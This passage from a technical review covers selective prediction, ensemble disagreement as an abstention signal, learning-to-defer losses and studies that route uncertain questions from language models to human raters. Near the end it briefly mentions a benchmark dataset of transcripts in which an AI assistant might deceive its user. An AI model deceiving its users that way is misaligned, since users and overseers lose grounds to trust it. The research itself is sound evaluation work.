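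In all 14 combinations, the tenth of the inputs with the highest standard deviation had a higher error rate than the tenth with the lowest. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark UnsafeBench, the rates were 45.8% and 16.6%. But the entropy of the average usually ranked inputs better. It gave the smallest area under the error curve in 11 of the 14 combinations, while the standard deviation did so in only 2. The difference was smaller at coverage between 90% and 100%, where the entropy did best in 9 combinations and the standard deviation in 5.

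Disagreement did even worse in a study of numerical predictions. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained ensembles of five networks on 20 datasets, with targets such as house prices and the age of a child's bones. Each network gives an estimate and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ensemble can abstain when the five estimates vary widely (disagreement) or when its combined interval is wide (low confidence). On 18 of the 20 datasets, the remaining predictions had larger errors when abstention was based on variance than when it was based on interval width.

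Width has a built-in advantage here. The estimate always lies inside the interval, so whenever the interval contains the true value, the error can't exceed the width. Rubi and Katz therefore also used a score that penalizes intervals for missing the true value. Disagreement still did worse than width on 13 of 19 datasets, possibly because this score also counts width. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.58 at detecting intervals that missed, while width scored 0.38, worse than guessing, because wide intervals miss less often. A rejector that Rubi and Katz trained together with the predictor scored 0.79 and selected better than disagreement on every dataset.

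### Doubt and disagreement

A short identity accounts for much of the split. For a yes/no question, let p₁, …, pₙ be the members' probabilities of "yes" and μ their average. Then

μ(1 − μ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty of the averaged answer, which is greatest when μ is 0.5. On the right-hand side, the average term is the uncertainty within individual members, and the variance term is the disagreement between them.

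| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Doubt | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The entropy of the average rises and falls with μ(1 − μ), so Weng and colleagues in effect compared the total with one of its parts. The entropy that Wei and colleagues use is also a sum, made up of the average entropy of the individual models and a term for how much the models differ. In the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues, the total did better on every task and the excess disagreement did worse on most. All three studies therefore support adding disagreement to doubt rather than replacing doubt with it.

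The two parts respond to different causes of error. If the question is noisy, meaning that the available information doesn't determine the answer, well-trained members all agree on a probability near 0.5. They disagree when the training data fit several rules that give different answers to a new case, as with the cow in the desert. The results of Rubi and Katz fit this account. The more the noise level varied from input to input, the worse disagreement did relative to width (a rank correlation of −0.87). But disagreement responded more than width to unusual inputs. In the fifth of each dataset at the extreme of the variable that best tracked error, the abstention rate rose by 13 percentage points with disagreement and by 5 with width. Rubi and Katz chose that variable after seeing the errors, so this evidence is weaker than a test on new data.

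The third study in favour of ensembles uses the disagreement term almost by itself. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train the same classifier many times from different random starting weights. For each input they fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, to the outputs, and they abstain where its variance is high. The fit sets a concentration α₀ so that

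α₀ + 1 = μ(1 − μ) / σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the members' probabilities for a class. The variance of the fitted distribution is μ(1 − μ) / (α₀ + 1). With two classes, substituting α₀ gives σ² again, so the method ranks yes/no questions by disagreement and would treat a question on which every member gives about 0.5 as one of the safest. With more classes it averages α₀ over them, and the ranking can differ.

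Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report better selective classification with ensembles than with evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution directly. Evidential deep learning can break down in training, giving every input nearly the same tiny variance, so that the inputs can't be ranked. The result favours ensembles, but it doesn't show that disagreement is better than an ordinary confidence score.

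The identity is a reason for the engineer to keep the probabilities from candidates A, B and C. If she converts each probability into a vote, every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1, so the doubt term is always zero and only disagreement is left.

### Errors that all members share

Neither term reveals an error that every member makes with confidence. Weng and colleagues found that such errors can be common. In 7 of their 14 combinations, the 15 prompts gave almost unanimous verdicts on the tenth of inputs with the least spread, but between 14.6% and 29.5% of those verdicts were wrong, though some of the benchmark's labels may be disputable. Shared mistakes are to be expected here because all 15 prompts went to the same model.

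Different models share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model, at least when writing code. Wei and colleagues looked at easy problems on which at least three of six programs were wrong. When all six programs came from GLM4-9B, at least five shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems. The figure was 49% when all six came from Qwen3-8B, and 6% when three came from each model. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that cross-model disagreement could look too low if the models have similar training data.

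Two models that are both wrong are unlikely to give the same program or written answer, because these can be wrong in many ways, but they always match on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and err independently. If their wrong answers never match, every answer they agree on is correct. On yes/no questions, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so about 16% of the answers they agree on (0.09/0.58) are wrong. The favourable results from open-ended tasks may therefore overstate what an engineer can expect from features that only judge statements true or false. Of these experiments, the safety classification is the closest to her situation, and disagreement alone did badly there.

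### Selective ensembles

Equally accurate models often give different answers to individual questions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. They can also differ in when they abstain. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 classifiers on a medical dataset, varying only their random starting weights. With a 10% error rate on the cases they answered, the classifiers' coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. So whether a patient's case gets an automatic answer can depend on a random seed.

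Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, designed a method to remove this dependence. It uses disagreement to decide when to abstain and comes with a proof:

1. Train n models with the same procedure, each time with a new random seed. (They also tried removing a single training example.)
2. Put the question to all n models and count the votes for the two most common answers, n_A and n_B.
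3. Calculate how often n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as this one.
4. If that probability is at most α, give the most common answer. Otherwise abstain.

With ten models, two possible answers and α = 0.05, the ensemble answers on a vote of nine to one (p = 0.021) but abstains on a vote of eight to two (p = 0.109). Ensembles of fewer than six models always abstain, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value above 0.05 (0.25 for three models).

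The mode prediction is the answer that the training procedure produces most often over all its random choices. For every question, the chance that the ensemble gives a different answer is proven to be at most α, so two separately trained ensembles rarely contradict each other. If each abstains with probability at most β, the chance that their outputs differ in any way, including when only one of them abstains, is at most 2(α + β). On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models gave no contradictory answers across different seeds, and for most datasets they abstained on 1% to 5% of the cases.

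The mode prediction can be wrong, as Black and colleagues note. This table shows what an ensemble of ten would do with a yes/no question, depending on how many of the models that the procedure could produce get it right:

| Share of possible models that are right | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96.5% | almost never | 3.5% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 95.2% |
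| 3% | almost never | 96.5% | 3.5% |

The guarantee holds in every row, but in the last row it means that the ensemble reliably repeats the typical model's mistake. A larger ensemble would repeat it even more reliably. The method removes errors caused by an unlucky random seed, but not errors caused by the data or the training procedure.

Models that agree on an answer may also have reached it in different ways. Black and colleagues compared the five input features that mattered most to each of several similarly accurate models on a credit-risk dataset. On average, two models shared fewer than two of their top five features, so they may disagree on unfamiliar cases.

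### Candidate truth features as an ensemble

None of these experiments used candidate truth features, and the analogy with ensembles is imperfect because candidates may track different targets, whereas the members of an ensemble all estimate the same one. Much of the members' disagreement is scatter around that target, so averaging helps. When Weng and colleagues averaged their 15 prompts, the probabilities fitted the labels better than those of the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations, even though they had picked that prompt with hindsight. But if candidate A tracks the truth and candidate B tracks human opinion, their average mixes the two, and there is no reason to expect it to be closer to the truth than A.

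The coin-toss test is similarly limited because it assumes that the votes are independent draws from one procedure. The probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained from different random starting weights nearly meet this assumption, and almost half of them repeated Alice's error about companies. An engineer who trained ten such probes would most likely get a split vote, and the system would correctly abstain on questions about companies. But if 95% of the probes that training can produce had learned Alice's opinion, the same test would return her wrong answer with a probability of 91%, because the vote measures which feature the search finds most often. If the engineer collects her candidates by different methods or from different layers of the network, they aren't draws from one procedure, and the probability in step 3 has no clear meaning.

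Different targets also make disagreement more regular. Because a human simulator repeats people's mistakes consistently, a few trusted labels may settle a whole pattern of disagreement, whereas random disagreements have to be judged case by case. This works only if the pattern means the same thing on later questions. Weng and colleagues tested a comparable choice. They used labels from UnsafeBench to select and recalibrate one prompt, and used the same labels to recalibrate the average of all 15 prompts. The single prompt gave better probabilities for all seven models on new images from UnsafeBench, but the average did better for six of the seven on the other benchmark without further adjustment. The engineer's move from checkable to uncheckable questions is probably a larger change than the one between these two benchmarks.

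## Learning to defer: weighing the system's errors against the human's

Deferral replaces the fixed reject cost with the human's error rate plus the cost of that person's time.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took this step from abstention to deferral in *Predict Responsibly*. They imagine a model that screens for melanoma and often misses the kind without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model's uncertain answer is better. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer even when it is fairly confident. They also point out that someone often has to make a decision even if the model abstains. For example, a judge has to rule on bail whether or not the software gives a risk score.

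### The system loss and the optimal rule

Let f(x) be the system's answer to question x, m the human's answer and y the correct one. The selection function g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it defers, and c is the consultation fee, the price of the person's time measured against an error that costs 1. The loss that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out for the system and the human together is then:

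L = E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + (1 − g(x)) · (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two parts counts for each question, depending on who answers it.

Write p_S(x) for the chance that the system is right about x and p_H(x) for the chance that the human is. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p_S(x), and deferring has an expected cost of 1 − p_H(x) + c. Comparing the two gives the optimal rule:

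defer if p_H(x) − c > p_S(x), otherwise answer

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a fee of zero, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove it with a fee in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). Recent work still starts from the same loss. For example, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) starts from it to handle experts whose skill changes over time.

The human may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's history, so p_H(x) can be higher than the accuracy of even the best possible predictor. The rejector also lacks that information, so it has to base its decision on how often the human is right on questions that look the same to the system.

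Madras and colleagues show that abstention is the special case of learning to defer in which the human has the same expected loss on every question. For example, if a person errs on 15% of every kind of question and each deferral carries a fee of 0.05, deferring always has an expected cost of 0.2, and the rule becomes Chow's rule with a reject cost of 0.2. If the system can abstain as well as defer, it should answer, abstain or defer according to which has the lowest expected cost.

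### The three candidates and a human reviewer

Suppose someone has to answer every question in the engineer's pattern table, so abstaining is no longer possible. A human reviewer errs on 40% of the questions where A stands alone and 45% of those where B or C does. The fee is 0.05. These figures are invented, like the rest of the table.

| Pattern | Questions | Majority's errors | Human's errors | Fees | Cost of deferring | Cheaper choice |
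|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 120 | 60 | 48 | 6 | 54 | defer |
| B alone | 100 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 50 | answer |
| C alone | 80 | 24 | 36 | 4 | 40 | answer |

When all three candidates agree, the system should answer no matter how good the reviewer is, because the fees for reviewing those 700 questions would come to 35 and the system makes only 28 errors on them.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
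| Defer only when A stands alone | 116 |
| Never defer | 122 |
| Defer wherever Chow's rule abstained (A or C alone) | 132 |
| Defer every flagged question | 172 |

Deferring wherever Chow's rule abstained is worse than never deferring because of the questions where C stands alone. The majority is wrong on 30% of them, which justifies abstaining at a reject cost of 0.2. But the human's errors and the fee come to 0.50 per question, so deferring all 80 adds 16 to the total. A flag that works well for abstaining can therefore work badly for deferring, which helps only when the human is sufficiently more reliable than the system on the same questions.

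Over all 300 flagged questions, the human is wrong on 43% and the majority on 31%. An engineer who looked only at these averages would never defer to the human, and would miss the one pattern where deferring helps.

If she could still leave questions unanswered for a penalty of 0.2, she wouldn't defer any of them. Abstaining would have a lower expected penalty than deferring unless the reviewer's error rate for a pattern was below 15%.

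### Training a "defer" option

A table works when there are only a few patterns. When the inputs are images or whole texts, hardly any two are alike, so a model has to learn from examples when to defer. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, but the system loss counts errors, so it stays the same after most steps and jumps after others. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize and should lead to the same decisions.

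Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. For a yes/no question, the model produces three scores, for "yes", "no" and "defer". The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum, which gives three positive shares t that add up to 1. The system then chooses the option with the largest share. For a training question with correct answer y and human answer m, the surrogate loss is:

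−log t_y − 1{m = y} · log t_defer

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the share of the correct answer rises. The right-hand term applies only if the human was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. The shares must add up to 1, so when both terms apply, lowering one limits how far the other can fall. If the human was wrong, only the left-hand term applies, and raising the share of "defer" does not reduce the loss.

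To see where this balance ends up, consider many questions that look the same to the system. Let η_yes and η_no be the probabilities that the correct answer is "yes" or "no". The average loss is

−η_yes log t_yes − η_no log t_no − p_H log t_defer

A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. These weights add to 1 + p_H, so the best shares are η_yes/(1 + p_H), η_no/(1 + p_H) and p_H/(1 + p_H). For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the human is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.39 for "yes", 0.17 for "no" and 0.44 for "defer". The system defers because "defer" has the largest share, and this is the correct choice because 0.8 is greater than 0.7. All three shares have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the probabilities.

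This property, called consistency, means that a model that perfectly minimizes the surrogate loss also minimizes the system loss. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves bounds for imperfect minimization. With one human, if the surrogate loss is within ε of its minimum, the system loss is within 2√(2ε) of its minimum, provided the chosen type of model can represent the optimal solution. For ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.28, more than twice the engineer's loss of 0.122 per question when she never defers. It falls below 0.03 only when ε is about 0.0001 or smaller. The bound therefore shows that better training eventually leads to better decisions, but it gives little assurance about a particular model.

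### Fees and additional experts

A consultation fee can make training harder. In the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option's weight is the highest cost among the options minus that option's own cost. Suppose the human is wrong and the fee is 0.05. Deferring then costs 1.05, a wrong answer costs 1 and the correct answer costs 0, so the weights are 0 for deferring, 0.05 for each wrong answer and 1.05 for the correct one. In a yes/no problem, the single wrong answer's weight of 0.05 has little effect. With 1,000 classes, the 999 wrong answers have a combined weight of about 50, so the model may learn to spread its probability too evenly.

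Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that adding experts causes a similar problem even without a fee. The usual surrogate loss for several experts adds a term for each expert who was right, so the denominator of the shares grows from 1 + p_H to 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the denominator is 9 instead of 1.8. The shares for "yes" and "no" in the earlier example shrink from 0.39 and 0.17 to 0.08 and 0.03, which makes the better answer harder to learn.

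In an experiment on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues added simulated experts who each specialized in five kinds of dog. The whole system became less accurate even though every new expert added knowledge. For each training example, their remedy keeps only the term for the expert with the highest deferral score among those who were right. An engineer with a panel of reviewers could face the same problem but could avoid it by estimating each reviewer's accuracy separately.

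### Estimating how often the human is right

The best shares also imply an estimate of the human's accuracy:

p_H = t_defer / (1 − t_defer)

In the earlier example this gives 0.444/0.556, or 0.8. But the formula gives a valid probability only if t_defer is at most 1/2, and softmax allows any share up to 1. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) gives an extreme case. If the human is always right and "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the best shares are 1/4 for "yes", 1/4 for "no" and 1/2 for "defer". A model that gave "defer" a share near 1 would make the same decision, but its estimate of the human's accuracy would be far above 1.

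They observed this in a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimated accuracy was greater than 1. After the estimates were capped at 1, they still overstated the human's accuracy, with a calibration error of 7.58%. Using t_defer itself as the estimate produced errors above 30%.

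The system can still make the right decisions with such estimates, because the best option may still get the largest share. But an engineer who wants to add a fee later, or to predict how many errors her reviewers will make, needs accurate probabilities.

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy replaces the softmax with a separate yes/no problem for each score, an approach known as one-vs-all. The score for "yes" learns to predict whether "yes" is correct, and likewise for "no". The score for "defer", s, learns to predict whether the human is right. Its part of the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) if the human was right and log(1 + eˢ) if not, and the estimate of the human's accuracy is

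p_H = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error fell to 3.01%. The new loss is also consistent, and in tasks from hate-speech detection to skin-lesion diagnosis its accuracy was similar to that of the softmax version or better. The price is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also note that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

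*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows a further weakness of the softmax version when there are several experts. Its estimate for each expert depends on the shares of all the others, so an error in one can spread to the rest. The one-vs-all estimates don't depend on each other in this way, though the experiments showed trade-offs between the two methods.

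The invalid estimates may come from the symmetry of the earlier losses rather than from the softmax function itself, as *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues. The paper proposes an asymmetric softmax loss that is consistent and keeps the estimates within the valid range.

### Adding a rejector to an existing system

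These methods train the predictor and the rejector together, which can help when the predictor is too simple to classify every case well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a problem with two groups of cases, where the human classifies the larger group perfectly. A predictor that can draw only one straight boundary would fit neither group well if it were trained on all the cases. If it is trained together with a rejector, the rejector can leave the larger group to the human, and the predictor can fit only the smaller one.

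The engineer's candidates are already fixed, so she needs a post-hoc rejector, which decides when to defer without changing the predictor. She loses nothing if she uses a full pattern table, because the table can already hold the best answer for each pattern, and no other predictor that sees only the patterns could do better.

Jitkrittum and colleagues studied such rejectors for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. The larger model has the role of the human expert, and the rule is the same. One of their methods gives every training example a target z:

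z = 1{second model right} − 1{first model right}

The target z is 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. A third model learns to predict z, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds the fee. If training minimizes the average squared error, the best prediction is the expected value of z, which is p_H(x) − p_S(x) when a human replaces the second model. For the three-candidate table, these values are 0.10 for A on its own, −0.35 for B and −0.15 for C. Only the value for A exceeds the fee of 0.05, so the system defers only in that case.

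In the more recent *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) imagine changing how often each kind of question occurs to reduce the system's errors, with a penalty for moving too far from the real frequencies. This gives the system's "ideal distribution", and the human has one too. The simplest version multiplies each question's frequency by e^(−error rate/γ), where a larger γ keeps the distribution closer to the real one. The system defers when a question's weight in the system's ideal distribution, divided by its weight in the human's, is small.

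With γ = 1, and ignoring a constant shared by every question, the ratio of the two weights is e^(−0.5)/e^(−0.4), or 0.90, when A stands alone. It is 1.42 for B and 1.16 for C. A fee of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of e^(−0.05), or 0.95, so the system again defers only when A stands alone. This version makes the same decisions as the optimal rule.

A second version changes the frequencies of questions and correct answers together. It is easier to compute, but it defers less readily than an optimal rule for a modified problem in which the answers the expert tends to get right count for more. Soen and colleagues learn the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the two ideal distributions. They report results that are competitive with earlier methods and more robust when they corrupted the data in various ways. An engineer can also change the deferral rate without retraining, which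 would help if reviewers have more time in some weeks than in others.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

A threshold on the system's confidence ignores who answers next. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it can still be optimal if it puts questions in the right order. Ranking questions by p_S(x) has to give the same order as ranking them by p_S(x) − p_H(x), the system's lead over the human. This always holds if the human is equally accurate on every question. It can also hold when the human's accuracy varies, as it does among the engineer's flagged questions:

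| Pattern | System right | Human right | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| C alone | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| B alone | 90% | 55% | +35 points |

The patterns have the same order in both columns, so deferring when confidence is below a threshold between 50% and 70% selects exactly the right questions. Deferring wherever Chow's rule abstained failed because the rule's 80% threshold came from the reject cost, not because confidence ranked the patterns badly.

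Suppose instead that the reviewer errs on 50% of the questions where A stands alone, 45% where B does and only 20% where C does. Deferring is then worthwhile only when C stands alone, which lowers the total cost from 122 to 118. A confidence threshold can't defer those questions without also deferring the less certain ones where A stands alone, and deferring both groups gives a total of 124. Deferring only A's questions gives 128 and deferring all the flagged questions gives 164, so no threshold does better than never deferring.

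Jitkrittum and colleagues show three situations in which deferring based on the first model's confidence works badly. The first is when the model it defers to is a specialist. They trained a small network on all the classes in ImageNet and a larger one on all the dog pictures but a varying fraction of the others. When the larger network had seen all the other pictures too, the small network's confidence worked about as well as anything else. When it had seen only 2% or 4% of them, the system became more accurate by also using the larger network's confidence, which led it to defer mainly pictures of dogs.

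Label noise causes the second failure. Some inputs may have no predictable answer, so the first model is rightly unsure about them and the second can't do any better. A confidence threshold still defers them, which wastes the fee. The researchers simulated this by assigning random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. Learned rejectors were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates because they could avoid deferring these images. The engineer faces a similar problem with questions beyond human knowledge, which may have correct answers that the reviewer can only guess.

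The third failure occurs when the data change between training and testing. In one experiment, the training set contained 500 images for each common class and only 50 for each rare one, while the test set contained the same number of images for every class. The larger model performed better on the rare classes, and a learned rejector could detect when to use it.

A learned rejector isn't always better than a confidence threshold. If nothing it observes predicts the human's errors, its best estimate of p_H(x) is the average, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. It can also overfit. In one of the dog experiments, a network with two hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on the training data but failed on new images.

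### A medical example

CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind and Google Research presented in July 2023, applied this comparison to medical images. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes how it learns when to use an existing diagnostic model's answer and when to defer to a clinician. For each training case, CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. It doesn't need the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough.

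CoDoC uses these cases to estimate how the model's advantage over clinicians varies with the confidence score. It typically accepts the model's answer when the score is close to 0 or 1 and defers in between. The boundaries depend on how accurate the clinicians are at each score, unlike a threshold taken from the reject cost. But two patients with the same score always get the same decision, even if a clinician would find one of the cases much easier.

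On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. In simulations where the model could sometimes act alone, clinicians had to read two thirds fewer cases. All of these results come from historical data. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as theoretical and note that clinicians may behave differently when they work with an AI system.

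In later medical work, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a system for staging liver fibrosis that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early fibrosis, so the choice between them depended on the stage of the disease.

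### Experts who receive advice

A human's accuracy also depends on what the human sees. The engineer could send the reviewer only the question, or add the candidates' answers or a relevant document. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) make this choice part of the deferral decision. For each question, the system chooses an expert and a source of advice, or no advice, before seeing the advice. The optimal policy first finds the advice option for each expert with the lowest sum of expected errors and advice price. It then adds each expert's fee and picks the expert with the lowest total.

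Suppose a document adds 0.03 to the loss for each deferred question and reduces the reviewer's error rate from 40% to 30% when A stands alone. The loss per deferred question is then 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.38, compared with 0.45 without the document, and the total for the 1,000 questions falls from 116 to 107.6. When C stands alone, deferring is worthwhile only if the document reduces the reviewer's error rate from 45% to below 22%.

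Montreuil and colleagues prove that multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice, an obvious way to train such a system, can give the wrong answer even with perfect training. In their example, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the other has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, the product ranks each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the expected costs without and with advice. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system chooses the second because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option the system would never use.

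The paper's own method uses one expert without advice as a reference. It estimates how often the reference is wrong, and how often each other option is wrong when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and an option is wrong in 60% of those cases and 10% of the others, the option's overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Every training question helps to estimate the reference's error rate, even if nobody paid for advice on it. In tests on two datasets, including the fact-checking set FEVER, the version trained with every source of advice had the lowest average loss at every fee.

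The method treats an expert as a fixed function that can answer the same question with and without advice. People can't forget an answer they have given, so an engineer would need different reviewers, or comparable groups of questions, to measure the effect of advice. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adapts rejectors to human experts who receive guidance from AI. It compares rejectors that explicitly predict whether the expert will be correct with one that learns this implicitly through a surrogate loss.

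### Using disagreement patterns as an input

The rejector can use inputs other than a confidence score. The engineer can give it the answers of A, B and C, or the pattern as a category, and let it learn p_H − p_S for each pattern. Given only the vote share, it couldn't distinguish the three splits and would never defer. The engineer could also add the candidates' probabilities and features of the question, such as its subject.

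Some indirect evidence suggests that such inputs help. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to a learned deferral method. When diagnosing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the method then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same score for diagnostic accuracy. The experiment didn't test patterns of disagreement among candidate truth features, so it doesn't show how much those would add.

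The training data must show how the human and the system perform on the same kinds of questions. In the standard methods, each training example consists of a question, its trusted label and a human's answer. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies obtaining such data and minimizing the system loss as the two main obstacles to learning the optimal rule. Much of the theory assumes this data is available, but *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers how to query experts when each query during training uses part of a budget.

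An engineer with several reviewers doesn't need all of them to answer every training case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains one model to predict whether a given reviewer will be right, using only one reviewer's answer per case. The model takes the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can learn what the reviewers have in common as well as how they differ. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many people could also help predict how someone new will decide.

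The engineer can also save on trusted labels. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, without a fee, cases where the system and the expert are both right or both wrong have no effect on which rejector is best. On yes/no questions, these are exactly the cases where the two give the same answer. The engineer can therefore ask the human first and buy trusted labels only for questions where the human and the majority differ. If they differ on a share D of the questions with some pattern, and the human is right on a share w of those, then

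p_H − p_S = D · (2w − 1)

For example, if the human and the majority differ on half the questions where A stands alone, and the human is right on 60% of those, the human's lead is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10, as in the table. A known fee only changes how large this lead must be for the system to defer. But if the system can also abstain, the engineer needs the error rates themselves, so she has to label some of the questions where the human and the majority agree.

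Detecting small differences still requires a lot of data. The human's lead of 0.10 when A stands alone is only 0.05 more than the fee. To be 95% confident from a measured lead of 0.10 that the true lead exceeds the fee, the engineer would need human answers to about 530 such questions, and trusted labels for the 265 or so on which the human and the majority differ. Her table has only 120. For C, about 31 questions would be enough, because the costs of answering and deferring are much further apart. But a wrong decision about a close case like A's does little harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the extra loss per question equals the difference between the two options' expected costs, which is 0.05 for A. Never deferring when A stands alone would therefore add only 6 to the total for the 1,000 questions.

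These estimates also have to hold for the questions the system later receives, but trusted labels come mostly from questions that people can check. If the reviewer's error rate when A stands alone rose from 40% to more than 45% on questions that people can't check, while the majority's stayed at 50%, deferring would be worse than answering.

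## What happened when uncertain questions were sent to people

Three recent studies used language models and paid raters to measure how accuracy changes when uncertain questions go to people. One found a clear gain, one found almost none, and one found a slight loss on average.

### Routing by agreement in fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

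A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained for this task, judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The system's answer was the most common verdict among these, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict, a form of self-consistency. With only two possible verdicts, this score lies between 0.5 and 1. It was fairly well calibrated.

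Jain and colleagues recruited 475 raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and did not select them for skill in fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority answer was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The system passed a sentence to the raters when its confidence was 0.62 or lower, meaning its 33 runs had split 20 to 13 or closer. It passed on 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, which is 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone. This gain amounts to about 30 sentences and is statistically significant. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences,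 so the gain may be smaller on new ones, although a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences. Under the deferral rule, sending these sentences to people is therefore worthwhile as long as the combined burden of collecting all the ratings for one sentence is counted as less than 0.108 of an error.

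Checking for agreement between runs still missed many errors. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences it kept. In more than half of its errors, then, a clear majority of runs gave the wrong verdict, and the system would not have shown the sentence to a person.

### A much smaller gain across several domains

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions. The eight datasets included factual questions that need a web search, graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers left out a ninth dataset because the AI was right on 98.3% of it. GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times, and 420 people from Prolific also gave answers. The researchers used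 40% of the questions to calibrate the confidence scores and set thresholds, then tested the routing on the other 952.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

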